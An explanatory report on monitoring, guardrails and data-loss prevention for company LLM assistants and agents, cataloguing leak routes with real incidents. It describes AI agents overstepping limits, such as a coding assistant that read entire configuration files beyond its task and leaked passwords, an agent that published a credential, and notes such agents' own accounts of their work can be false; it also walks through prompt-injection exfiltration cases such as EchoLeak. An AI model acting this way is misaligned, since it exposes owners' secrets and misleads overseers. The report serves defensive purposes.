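# Observability, guardrails and data-leak monitoring for LLM applications inside companies

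## What does a company need to see and control when its staff use AI?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Staff usually use one through an LLM application, which is software that sends text to a model and uses the reply. Some applications are chat assistants, which help with tasks such as tidying up an email. Others are agents, which take several steps by themselves and act through tools such as search, email or code. To be of much use at work, both kinds need company material such as contracts, customer records or program code, and agents usually also need permission to change things.

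A company has to know what LLM applications did with its data and block some of their actions. Its ability to do either depends on where it can place logging or checks along the path of a request.

A hypothetical firm has 2,000 staff who send 100,000 prompts a day, an average of fifty each. A prompt is the text that goes to the model. The firm has a customer database, the source code of its product, and accounts it has not yet published, none of which it would want a competitor or a journalist to see.

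### The path of a request

One of the firm's salespeople asks an assistant what the company promised a certain customer last year and requests a draft renewal offer. The application identifies her from her login. It combines her request with the earlier turns of the conversation and standing instructions from whoever configured the assistant. Then it searches for relevant documents, a step called retrieval, and copies passages from them into the prompt. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook and Teams, this search runs through Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to a company's files and mail. According to Microsoft's training material, Copilot reaches only data that the employee can already open. Companies often set these permissions through role-based access control (RBAC), which grants permissions to job roles and assigns people to those roles. If the permissions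 are too broad, the assistant can retrieve documents that the employee should not see.

The model receives the whole bundle, of which the salesperson typed perhaps two lines. It may answer at once, or it may return a tool call, which is a request to run a function or reach another system, say to look up the customer's past orders. OpenAI's developer guide describes the exchange in five steps:

1. The application sends the model a request, with a list of the tools it could call.
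2. The model returns a tool call.
3. The application runs the code.
4. The application sends the result back to the model in a second request.
5. The model returns a final reply, or more tool calls.

Step 3 matters most for control. The model cannot look up an order or send an email by itself; the application does that. Software can therefore refuse the model's request before the application acts on it, though that software does not always belong to the company whose data is at stake. Software can also block a reply before it reaches the screen, and Copilot runs security, compliance and privacy checks at that point.

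Engineers record a path like this as a trace. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, defines a trace in its *Observability primer* as the path of a single request through a system, and a span as one unit of work within it, with a name and a time. Munaf (2026), a lead reliability engineer at TikTok, describes what the trace of one chat request should contain in the conference talk *Observability for LLMs*. It should show the application building the prompt, converting the question into a form suited to search, searching, re-ranking the documents it finds, calling the model, looking up an order, calling the model again for the final answer, and checking whether the documents support that answer. Engineers who record only the last model call cannot tell whether a bad answer came from the model or the search.

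### Who holds the logs and who can place a check

When a company buys an AI assistant from a vendor, the vendor runs nearly everything. For Copilot, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the full stack, including the model, the infrastructure and the safety systems. The customer sees what the vendor logs. Microsoft's audit records cover who used Copilot, when and in which program, which files it opened to compose the reply, what sensitivity labels those files carried, and whether Microsoft's detectors flagged an attack. The documented message fields contain identifiers and flags rather than the text of prompts and replies, but administrators can view that text in another Microsoft console. The company can tighten file permissions, withhold licences and adjust the policy settings the vendor offers, but it generally cannot insert its own check between the model and the reply.

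A company can see and control far more in an application it builds itself. Its developers write the code that assembles the prompt and runs the tools, so they decide what to log and can put a check at any step. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for such developers, describes automatic checks on the user's input, tool calls and the final output, plus a pause in which a person approves or rejects an action. But the developers have to set up these checks themselves, and they can easily leave gaps. In OpenAI's toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer, so the tool calls in between need their own checks. A company with several such applications can send all their calls to AI models through a gateway, a single server that can log and check them, but a gateway on model traffic can't show what a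 tool did after the call.

Microsoft, which sells ready-made assistants, advises companies to start with them because they leave the customer the least to design and secure. That reasoning is sound but incomplete, because these assistants also give the customer fewer places to monitor what happens and intervene.

Agents complicate this, whether a company buys or builds them, because they act in its systems with an employee's permissions. The record of one task is split among the agent's own trace, the model provider's logs, and the logs of every system the agent accessed, where its actions may look just like the employee's. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* describes a small version of this problem.

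The five cooperating agents in that paper (2026) each write their own log, so following a request from one agent to the next requires joining the logs. When a provider hosts an agent, the provider holds its log. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform Private Preview*, the manual for a product that copies such logs into a customer's own database, lists separate logs for custom agents and for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The product can fetch only the last 30 days of either log.

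A complete application trace records an agent's prompts and tool calls, but as *AgentSight* (2025) points out, it misses actions outside the application's own process, such as when a script the agent wrote starts another program. Tools that monitor the operating system detect that program but not its purpose, so they cannot distinguish a harmless task from a malicious one. If the company controls the application, it can put a check on the tool call. It can also put a check on the system that receives the call, for example by setting a database to block bulk exports regardless of who or what requests them.

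A company has no logs of shadow AI, meaning AI tools or accounts that staff use for work without its approval or knowledge, and it cannot put checks inside those tools. When a developer at the invented firm pastes source code into a personal chatbot account, only the developer and the chatbot's provider have a record of it. Such use is common. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) reports that 47% of workplace AI conversations take place under personal identities, based on data from the platform of LayerX, a security firm that Akamai bought. The problem also came up in workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in 2025. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that staff who have an authorized tool may still take certain questions to a personal account, sometimes on a personal device.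 The company can at least monitor outgoing text on its own laptops and network, and Microsoft's audit log has a separate record type for outside AI applications, but the company has no monitoring or logs on an employee's own phone.

### Why ordinary monitoring falls short

Operations teams usually monitor whether software is up, fast and free of errors. When a web service handles a request, it normally returns the status code 200, which a dashboard counts as a success. Munaf writes that an LLM application can return 200 and "still be wrong, unsafe, or useless". If the assistant gives the salesperson another customer's discount terms, the dashboard still counts the request as a success.

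Munaf describes an incident in which complaints rose even though the error rate stayed normal and replies came only slightly more slowly. The memory of the graphics processors running the model was filling up, so fewer retrieved documents fitted into each prompt, more replies broke off at the length limit, and the answers got worse.

Microsoft's security team gives a hypothetical case with higher stakes. An email agent asks a research agent to look something up on the web. The research agent fetches a page containing a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in content that a model reads and may follow as if they came from its user. The research agent passes the text on, and the email agent trusts it and forwards confidential documents to outsiders. This kind of unauthorized data transfer is called exfiltration. The health metrics show no problem throughout, because every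 component worked as built.

Failures are harder to diagnose when they appear long after their cause. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an outdated memory entry at step 3 of an agent's work that causes a visible failure only at step 18. Similarly, Microsoft says that each turn of a conversation may look harmless even when the turns together lead the model to behave in ways it shouldn't. It recommends giving each conversation one identifier that stays the same across all its turns.

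In ordinary services, programmers fix in advance which messages can pass between components, so a list of calls shows much of what happened. In an agent system, the model composes the inputs and outputs as it runs, and *Agent System Operations* (2026) concludes that a trace has to include them at each step. This requires content capture, which means storing the text of prompts, replies and tool inputs, not just metadata such as time, user and token count. Tokens are the small units of text, often parts of words, that models read and vendors bill for. With content capture, a company's monitoring system fills up with confidential text.

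### Observability, guardrails and data loss prevention

Observability means recording enough about a system to work out afterwards what it did and why. A guardrail is a check outside the model that allows, changes, blocks or escalates an input, an output or an action. Data loss prevention (DLP) predates LLM applications. Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* credits NIST with a definition that covers detecting and preventing the unauthorized use and transmission of sensitive data. In practice, DLP is software that looks for confidential data leaving permitted places and warns about it or blocks it.

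Suppose an accountant at the invented firm asks an agent to compare the unpublished accounts with a competitor's published figures. The agent opens a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to email the accounts to an outside address. The model follows the instruction and returns a tool call to send the email.

A guardrail on the email tool can stop the message at this point. It checks the recipient against a list of permitted domains and, because the recipient's domain is not on the list, holds the message until the accountant approves or rejects it. Without this guardrail, the message goes to the mail server, where DLP software scans it for passages or figures from the accounts. The software scans emails from the agent and the accountant in the same way, so it needs no information about the agent. Observability does not stop the message, but it gives the investigator a trace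 showing the web page, the hidden instruction and the tool call in order. The firm can then see that the accountant did nothing wrong and look for other agents that read the same page.

Each can fail where another works. Traditional DLP relies on exact matches, fingerprints of known documents and fixed patterns. Akamai, which sells a rival approach, argues that it copes badly with fragments and with copied text spread over many prompts. If the agent had paraphrased the accounts, a DLP scan might well have missed them, but the check on the recipient would still have stopped them. An attacker with an address at a permitted domain would get past that check. DLP and guardrails also overlap, since a DLP scan that runs on prompts before they reach the model is itself a guardrail. Nobody can judge how well either works without logs. Elastic's *LLM and agentic AI observability*, the documentation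 of a monitoring product, lists finding out whether a guardrail was right to block a reply as one use of logs.

The firm could also plant a canary token in the accounts folder. This is a fake secret, such as an invented password, that raises an alarm when anyone uses it. Honest employees have no reason to try the password, so an alarm deserves attention. Most detectors give less clear signals, and four quantities describe how far to trust them.

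Recall is the share of real cases that a detector catches. If 100 of the firm's 100,000 daily prompts contain confidential data and the detector flags 90 of those, its recall is 90%.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. At a rate of 1%, the detector flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless prompts.

Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that are real. Here that is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%.

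The base rate is the share of prompts that contain what the detector looks for, which is one in a thousand in this example. The lower the base rate, the more false alarms outnumber real ones, even if the detector is wrong about very few prompts.

With these numbers, catching all 100 leaks would raise precision to only about 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to about 47%. A buyer who is told only the recall therefore cannot estimate how many false alarms the security team will have to review.

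### Who wants what from monitoring

Rao and colleagues sort the monitoring of AI systems into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Inside a company, most of these have a natural owner. The chief information security officer (CISO) wants to notice attacks and leaks and to reconstruct them afterwards, which requires records of identities, tool calls and often the text of prompts. The IT department wants to know about delays, errors and cost, and can get most of that from metadata. The legal department wants evidence that the company kept to its contracts and the law, but it also has to worry about the logs, since they contain personal data about staff and customers. The business units want to know whether the tools give good answers and save time, and would rather not have guardrails interrupt their work. These aims conflict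 over the text of prompts, because an investigator would like to keep it for a year, while a lawyer might prefer that the company had never stored it.

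## By what routes does company data leak through AI tools?

Company data leaks through AI tools by seven main routes, only some of which involve an attacker. Exposure means that data reached a place where it should not be, while proven harm means that someone then used it, for example by logging in with a stolen password. Most public cases establish only exposure, partly because a company can rarely tell what a stranger did with a copy. Public cases are also poor evidence of how common leaks are, because a leak becomes known only when a journalist, a researcher or the company itself discloses it.

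### Staff paste data into public or personal accounts

An employee who wants a contract summarized can paste it into a public chatbot. The provider then holds a copy under the terms of the employee's account. The company has no agreement that would let it limit how long the provider keeps the copy or demand its deletion.

On January 27, 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. Gottumukkala was at the time acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends federal networks. CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, blocked ChatGPT for its staff, but according to Mediaite's *Trump's Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT*, Gottumukkala had requested special access from CISA's information office soon after joining. Public TV,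 an Indian news outlet, adds that none of the documents were classified, but that they included contracting files marked "for official use only".

The department's monitoring raised several alerts in the first week of August alone, but it could not recover documents that had already been uploaded. The department then reviewed whether the uploads had exposed federal information, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, which cites four officials. In a letter of February 5, US Senator Grassley (2026) asked Gottumukkala for a list of the documents, the findings of the review, and whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. He also asked for the actual scope of the access, which CISA had described as "short-term and limited". The case establishes that the files were exposed, but none of these accounts shows that an outsider read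 or used them.

The department was better placed to notice than most companies because it blocked the tool by default, gave only a few people exceptions, and watched for uploads. It could also have blocked those people from uploading marked documents, since a fixed phrase such as "for official use only" is about the easiest thing for DLP software to find. Neither the alert nor the block would have worked on a personal phone.

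Employees can also publish a chat without meaning to, because many assistants let users share a conversation through a link that anyone can open. In July 2026 the news site 404 Media found large numbers of Claude chats and small applications in Google's search results. The material included meeting notes and a dashboard apparently made to analyze medical billing (Cox, 2026, *Anthropic criticized for privacy-by-design failures due to alleged exposure of user data*). A company can at least search Google for shared chats and applications that mention its name or products.

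### An assistant processes material that a policy excludes

A company can put a sensitivity label such as Confidential on an email or document, then set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that keeps labelled items out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Because Microsoft's software enforces that policy, a fault in the software can disable it while the company's settings look unchanged.

In early 2026, Microsoft acknowledged in service advisory CW1226324 that a "code issue" let Copilot Chat pick up emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the problem on January 21. Microsoft issued the advisory on February 3, said on February 10 that a fix was rolling out, and expected to finish by February 24. The first report shows only that the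 bug existed by January 21, though some accounts treat that as the day it appeared. Office365ITPros asks whether the bug had always been there or arrived with a later change.

The fault did not affect inboxes, but it could still expose incoming messages, because sent replies often include them below the new text. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* also makes this point.

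Microsoft replied that nobody had seen data they were not already authorized to see, according to a paraphrase in Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026). This is plausible, since drafts and sent mail normally belong to the person asking the question. But it does not answer the customers' complaint. They had written the policy to keep certain text away from an AI tool, and the tool processed that text anyway for at least twenty days. The case therefore shows exposure to a system rather than to a person, and it does not show harm.

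Customers had little help in noticing the fault. Microsoft's first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages". The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports that the alert went largely unnoticed until the news site BleepingComputer covered it two weeks later. The specialist who wrote the Office365ITPros article had an affected account but learned of the fault from a reader's comment.

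The same author then ran a test that any customer could copy, sending a message labelled Confidential about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot Chat about the project. The fix had already arrived, so Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. A company that ran this test every week, with a dummy message in each mail folder, would probably have found the fault before Microsoft announced it.

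### Retrieval finds files whose permissions were always too broad

Data can also leak when every control works as configured. Suppose someone in the invented firm's personnel department once saved a salary spreadsheet on an internal site that all staff can open. It went unread for years only because nobody knew it was there. Then a salesperson asks the assistant what people in her role usually earn. Because she has permission to open the spreadsheet, the assistant finds it and gives her the figures.

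Business Insider reported in November 2024 that after some of Microsoft's customers switched on Copilot, it could show employees an executive's inbox or sensitive personnel documents. Harm from this kind of exposure inside a company is hard to prove, since an employee who has seen a colleague's salary may use it in a pay negotiation without mentioning the source.

This is the only route where a company can find the problem before anything leaks. Before it hands out the first licence, the IT department can run a report, without AI, of which internal sites are open to all staff. Afterwards, an investigator can search Copilot's audit records for personnel files opened in a salesperson's session. Ordinary file monitoring is less useful because an employee opening a file she is allowed to open does not look like an incident.

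Correcting years of permissions takes time. As a stopgap, Microsoft offers Restricted Content Discovery, which hides chosen sites from Copilot. Office365ITPros recommends it to every organization with Copilot licences. The feature doesn't change permissions, so an employee who knows where the spreadsheet is can still open it.

### Hidden instructions lead an assistant to send data out

Prompt injection can cause a leak when an assistant reads outside material, has access to confidential files and can contact an outside server. The standard example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email and add it to the prompt alongside internal documents. The model could then follow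 the instructions and send details from those documents to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak showed that this kind of leak is possible, but nobody has shown that an attacker used the flaw to obtain real company data.

A customer who had been attacked would have had very little evidence of it. The email would have looked ordinary, the employee's question was normal, and nearly all the processing took place inside Microsoft's service. Microsoft's own detectors are likely to miss a new technique. The best remaining clue is a request to an unfamiliar outside address right after the assistant replies, which the company can see only if it passes through a device or network the company monitors.

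Customers also depend on how quickly the vendor takes a warning seriously. PromptArmor (2026), a security firm, reported a data-leak flaw in Notion AI, the assistant built into the document and project software Notion, on December 24, 2025. Five days later it was told that the report did not apply and the case was closed. PromptArmor published its findings on January 7, and Notion's team contacted the firm the same day. PromptArmor suggests, among other remedies, blocking network requests to unapproved outside domains. Until Notion builds this into its product, customers can only switch the feature off or limit what it can read.

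### A supplier is breached or careless

The company that sells an AI tool often passes data on to other companies, which the customer may never have heard of. One of these is Fireworks AI, an inference provider, meaning a company that runs models on its own servers for other businesses. It has more than 10,000 customers, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

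Fireworks suffered two breaches in October 2026. On October 6 it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials, the passwords and keys that people and programs log in with. On October 23 attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted some of its research machines, and the next day they used that access to reach Fireworks' development machines. Across the two incidents, attackers took billing information, datasets and customers' secrets. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*, Fireworks linked the attack to a group that makes money by reselling stolen access to language models.

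Notion was among the customers affected. It used Fireworks to run some of the models in its product and to classify customers' chats for a feature called Insights, which shows administrators how their staff use AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) sets out what followed:

- On November 2, Fireworks told Notion that attackers had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data.
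- By the next morning Notion had disconnected its systems from Fireworks, and on November 4 it deleted its data there.
- On November 6, Fireworks warned that the attackers might have reached customer data as well.
- On November 8, Fireworks confirmed the final dataset, which included chat transcripts from Insights.
- On November 9, Notion wrote to the affected customers, who accounted for less than 1% of its workspaces.

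For most of these workspaces, the transcripts did not identify the writer or the company and contained no tool-call results. Cornelißen points out that this protection is limited, because a customer's name or a password typed into the chat is still readable. By November 17, Notion had also reported that keys to outside services had been exposed, according to *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026).

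Fireworks should not have had the transcripts, because it had promised Notion by contract that it would not retain data. Notion wrote afterwards that "during our investigation we learned that data was retained". Cornelißen reasonably concludes that such a clause is a promise and not a technical barrier. Notion's own no-retention commitment to large customers was also narrower than a customer might assume. It covered requests to model providers but not features such as Insights, for which Notion has to store the chats. Insights was meant to give administrators a better view of AI use, and it created the store of text that leaked.

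Notion's customers could not have detected any of this from their own logs. They had no sign of it until the email of November 9, 34 days after Fireworks discovered the first breach and 16 days after attackers reached the development machines. European customers then had to act quickly, because data protection law gives a company 72 hours from learning of a personal data breach to notify the authority where notification is required. Notion advised customers to treat the data as exposed and replace any password or key that staff had pasted into a chat. Notion does not describe anyone using the stolen text in its advisory. This exposure is more serious than the CISA uploads because attackers certainly had the text, but harm has not yet been proven.

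Another Fireworks customer, Cursor, did suffer proven harm. *An update on our recent security incident*, which the maker of the popular AI code editor published on November 13, describes the attack. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area holding traces of coding agents, mostly from 2025, which Cursor's terms allowed it to use for training models. The attacker obtained the key and copied the data. A small number of the traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these to get into several of Cursor's internal tools, and from there reached archived source code, customer support emails and further credentials. On October 29 the attacker used one of those further credentials to plant a malicious copy of another company's extension in Cursor's marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

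Cursor reported that fewer than 0.05% of users outside its privacy mode had traces in the stolen data, and that less than 0.01% of customers had keys exposed. But the attacker needed only one working credential to get into the next system, so the share of customers affected at the first step is a poor guide to how far an attacker can get. Recording full traces for observability also creates a risk, because a coding agent's trace contains any secrets the agent came across.

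Cursor's monitoring caught the intruder, though Cursor does not say how soon. The attacker also used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's license data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks to work in. Uber's alerts never fired, according to David (2026) in *Fireworks AI Breach*. An attacker's login with valid credentials looks like the supplier's unless the company also checks where it comes from. Cursor has since tightened network restrictions so that a stolen credential will not work from an unexpected location, and David recommends the same restrictions for every key a company gives to a vendor.

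Criminals who hijack a company's AI model accounts also leave a trace on its bill. Greig quotes Google's incident responders, who have seen victims incur fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day and, in some cases, $1 million in total. A spending alert costs little and may go off before any security tool does.

Some suppliers leak data without an intruder. In October 2026 the research outlet Cybernews reported that 302.ai, a platform that gives customers access to many AI models, had left a storage area open. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026) also mentions business documents. Cybernews did not confirm any malicious access, so this too is exposure. Customers could have learned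 of the leak only from 302.ai or from whoever found the files. Suppliers themselves may not know when their systems are breached. Faisal's *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (2026) describes an experiment in which planted secrets revealed three providers that had been breached without noticing.

### Browser extensions read AI sessions

Most people use chat assistants in a web browser, and many install browser extensions such as ad blockers or translation tools. An extension with permission to read web pages can read the prompt as the employee types it and the reply as it appears. Encryption does not prevent this, because it protects text crossing the network and the extension reads it inside the browser. Paying for an approved account with good contract terms does not prevent it either, because the extension can read that session as easily as a personal one.

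In December 2025 Koi Security, which sells software for vetting extensions, reported that a free Chrome extension, Urban VPN Proxy, was copying users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants. The extension had more than six million users, many of whom had presumably installed it for privacy. The copying began with an update in July 2025. Browsers normally install updates automatically, so existing users got the new function without choosing it. Koi found the same code in seven more of the publisher's extensions, bringing the total to over eight million users. It reported that the conversations went to an affiliated data broker for marketing analysis.

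Commercial use of this sort goes beyond exposure, although the public evidence does not trace any particular company's secrets to a buyer. A company that manages its employees' browsers could have seen the extension and its permissions in the inventory, but the July change would have been harder to notice because the extension's name stayed the same. Allowing only approved extensions avoids much of the problem if someone also reviews updates. A gateway does not help, because the extension's copy does not pass through it.

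### Agents print or publish secrets during routine work

Coding agents come across secrets all the time because programs need passwords and keys to reach databases and other services, and developers often keep these in configuration files. An agent working on the program may read those files, run commands that contain the secrets, and write text that later becomes public.

Apiiro, a security vendor, traced leaked secrets to a convenience feature in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asks before it runs certain commands, and the developer can tell it not to ask again. Claude Code then saves the approved command in a file, including any password in the command, and a developer who publishes the project may publish that file too. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets, including database passwords,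 in 1,994 public repositories (online folders of program code) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Anyone could have read these secrets, but the figure does not measure break-ins.

AI coding agents can also leak images. Glow Labs, a research group, found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organizations on public GitHub pages. The agents needed a way to share screenshots and used workarounds that made them public, according to *AI Coding Agents Expose 13,000 Internal Images on GitHub* (Ticong, 2026). The images included billing records, according to *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026). A scanner that searches text for password-like strings would miss a screenshot of an invoice.

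In another case, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, a coding assistant leaked live passwords by reading more than it needed. It could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected all the settings stored on the computer. It had read entire configuration files in this way across ten sessions. Part of the evidence is the assistant's own account of what it did, which deserves some caution because such accounts can be false. A log of the commands it ran would be better evidence.

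On November 21, 2026, Together AI, another inference provider, disclosed a leak in which an outsider used the leaked material. One of its coding agents had included a credential in code that it added to a public GitHub repository. The credential opened a private store of customer prompts, which Together AI had collected for software testing, mainly on four days in June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an outsider downloaded the prompts, and TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that the outsider then tested secrets found in them. The agent's mistake was a supplier breach for Together AI's customers, who had no way to see it coming.

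The company running the agent has a good chance of stopping this kind of leak, because the secret usually passes through a step the company controls. Software can scan each code change for credentials before it leaves the company, and Cursor added such scanning to all its repositories after its own incident. If a secret gets out anyway, the company has to replace it even after deleting the file, since someone may already have a copy.

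The table sets out who is in a position to notice each kind of leak, and what they would probably notice first.

| Route | What the cases establish | Who can detect it | Earliest sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff paste data into public or personal accounts | Exposure (CISA) | The company, on devices and networks it manages; nobody at the company if the employee uses a personal phone | An alert on an upload to an AI site |
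| An assistant processes excluded material | Exposure to the tool, not to other people (CW1226324) | The vendor, or a customer who tests the policy | A dummy confidential message turning up in a reply |
| Retrieval finds files with overly broad permissions | Exposure inside the company (Copilot customers) | The IT department | A permissions report showing a confidential folder open to all staff |
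| Hidden instructions lead an assistant to send data out | A working demonstration, with no known victims (EchoLeak) | Mainly the vendor for a bought assistant; the company for one it built | A request to an unfamiliar outside address just after a reply |
| A supplier is breached or careless | Exposure (Notion, 302.ai); proven harm (Cursor) | The supplier; the company only where it logs the supplier's access | A supplier's key in use from an unexpected location, a jump in the model bill, or often just the supplier's notice |
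| Browser extensions read AI sessions | Commercial use of conversations (Urban VPN Proxy) | The IT department, if it manages the browsers | A new extension, or an update to an old one, that can read AI sites |
| Agents print or publish secrets | Exposure (Apiiro, Glow Labs); use by an outsider (Together AI) | The team that runs the agent | A scanner's alert on a code change before publication |

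## How much sensitive data goes into AI tools, and how reliable are the figures?

Public cases show how company data leaks, but not how often employees put it at risk. Most published figures on frequency come from security companies that record how their customers' employees use AI and sell software to control that use. Their estimates of how often employees enter sensitive data range from 2.6% to 39.7%. These estimates can't be averaged or ranked because the companies count different things and define "sensitive" differently. They do show that the practice is routine, but a company has to measure its own rate.

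### What the percentages count

LayerX, the firm Akamai bought, runs software in employees' browsers and counts conversations. According to its *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026), 6.48% of its customers' AI conversations contained sensitive data. Cyberhaven, which tracks how data moves through companies, counts interactions such as prompts and pastes. According to its *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026), 39.7% of interactions involved sensitive data, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the data was sensitive.

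Harmonic Security, a third vendor, found sensitive information in 8.5% of prompts in 2024, according to Security Boulevard's *Almost 10% of GenAI Prompts Include Sensitive Data*. The company's *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026) reports 579,113 sensitive instances in 22,458,240 prompts and file uploads for all of 2025, or 2.6%.

| Source | Sample | Unit | What counts as sensitive | Result |
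| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LayerX | Customers' browsers; number of companies not given | Conversations | Personal, financial, and IT and security data | 6.48% |
| Cyberhaven | 222 companies, hundreds of thousands of employees | Interactions | Whatever each customer's own rules mark as sensitive | 39.7% |
| Security Boulevard, on Harmonic's 2024 data | Tens of thousands of prompts | Prompts | Mostly customer and employee data | 8.5% |
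| Harmonic Security, 2025 data | 22.5 million prompts and uploads in the US and UK | Instances per prompt or upload | Mostly code, legal and financial material | 2.6% |

The result can vary many times over depending on the unit measured. Suppose that on one day 40 of the invented firm's 2,000 employees send a total of 100 prompts containing confidential data, out of 100,000 prompts sent across the firm. That is 0.1% of prompts but 2% of employees. If the 100 prompts include long documents, they might hold 10% of all the text sent. Over a month, 300 different employees, or 15% of staff, might send at least one such prompt, even if the share of prompts stays at 0.1%. A survey measuring the share of companies with the problem would count the whole firm as one of them.

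Counting conversations also gives a higher percentage than counting prompts, because one sensitive prompt makes the whole conversation sensitive. LayerX's conversations average 5.09 prompts. If each sensitive conversation contained only one sensitive prompt, LayerX's 6.48% of conversations would equal about 1.3% of prompts, half of Harmonic's rate for 2025.

Figures that give a percentage of companies are the easiest to misread. The title of Harmonic Security's *All Organizations Now Have Employees Using China-Based AI Tools* (2026) is correct for the 79 organizations Harmonic monitored, since each had at least one such employee, but half of them had four or fewer such employees.

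### What counts as sensitive

Most of LayerX's 6.48% is personal data, which appears in 5.81% of conversations and includes names, email addresses and phone numbers. An employee who pastes in an ordinary email to improve its wording could well add to this count. Financial data appears in 0.96% of conversations and IT and security data in 0.94%, so between 1% and 1.9% contain one or both. LayerX lists no category for source code or legal documents, the two largest categories in Harmonic's 2025 data (26.5% and 22.3% of instances), so the two vendors are largely measuring different things.

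Cyberhaven uses its customers' own rules to decide what counts as sensitive, and leaves out customers that mark all their data as sensitive. This is useful because each company knows best what it wants to protect, but it means the 39.7% partly reflects how strict the rules are. A company could raise its rate just by labelling more files as sensitive. Cyberhaven also presents the same finding in a less alarming way, saying that the average employee enters sensitive data into AI tools once every three days.

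Harmonic Security found sensitive data in 8.5% of prompts in late 2024. Its *GenAI Data Exposure* (2025) gives 4.37% for the second quarter of 2025, and its figure for 2025 as a whole was 2.6% of prompts and uploads. The fall is more likely to reflect a change in Harmonic's detector, its customers or the tools it covered than more careful staff. In the 2024 sample, customer data made up more than 45% of the sensitive material and code less than 6%, but in 2025 code was the largest category and customer data was not in the top five. Employees' habits probably did not change that much in a year.

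The measured rate of sensitive data depends partly on which tools a study covers. SiliconANGLE's *Study finds nearly one in 10 generative AI prompts in business disclose* (2025) names five chat assistants in the 2024 study. The 2025 data covers 665 tools. Translation and design tools account for 28% of the 2025 prompts but very little of the sensitive data, and excluding them raises that year's rate from 2.6% to about 3.5%.

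The figures for uploaded files differ from those for prompts. Harmonic Security found sensitive content in nearly 22% of uploaded files in the second quarter of 2025 and 26.4% in the third. Two quarters are weak evidence of a trend, though Harmonic's *Over a Quarter (26%) of Uploads to GenAI Tools Contain Sensitive Data* describes leakage "at an accelerating rate".

Harmonic's figures for Chinese AI tools are even harder to reconcile. In 2025 it found 6,610 sensitive instances in 925,519 prompts to these tools, or about 0.7 per 100. For the first half of 2026 it lists about 17,100 instances in some 28,000 prompts and files, or about 60 per 100. This may be because the later total includes only prompts its software had already flagged, but Harmonic does not say so. LayerX found sensitive data in 12.63% of conversations with DeepSeek, one of the same tools.

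None of the three vendors gives its detector's recall or false positive rate with these results, so the figures could be very inaccurate. The detector in the earlier example flagged 1,089 of the invented firm's 100,000 prompts, but only 90 of those contained sensitive data. A vendor that published the share of flagged prompts would report that 1.1% contained sensitive data, when the true share was 0.1%.

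### Personal accounts and model training

In LayerX's data, 47.11% of workplace AI conversations took place under personal identities and 52.89% under corporate ones. Some employees log in with a work email address but use a personal license, often a free one. Akamai says conversations of this kind make up 14.4% of all workplace AI conversations, but its own chart and LayerX's report both give 14.4% as their share of conversations under corporate identities, which is about 7.6% of the total. Together with the conversations under personal identities, about 55% took place outside a company license.

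Akamai writes that data in these accounts "was being used by the LLM for public model training", and LayerX also states this as fact. Harmonic writes more cautiously that such data "may train public models". Neither Akamai nor LayerX mentions account settings, though several major assistants, including ChatGPT, let people with personal accounts turn training off. LayerX doesn't report recording who had done so. The claim is probably true of many of these conversations, because many people never change a default setting, but nobody has counted them. Even with training off, the provider still has a copy of the conversation, which an intruder could steal.

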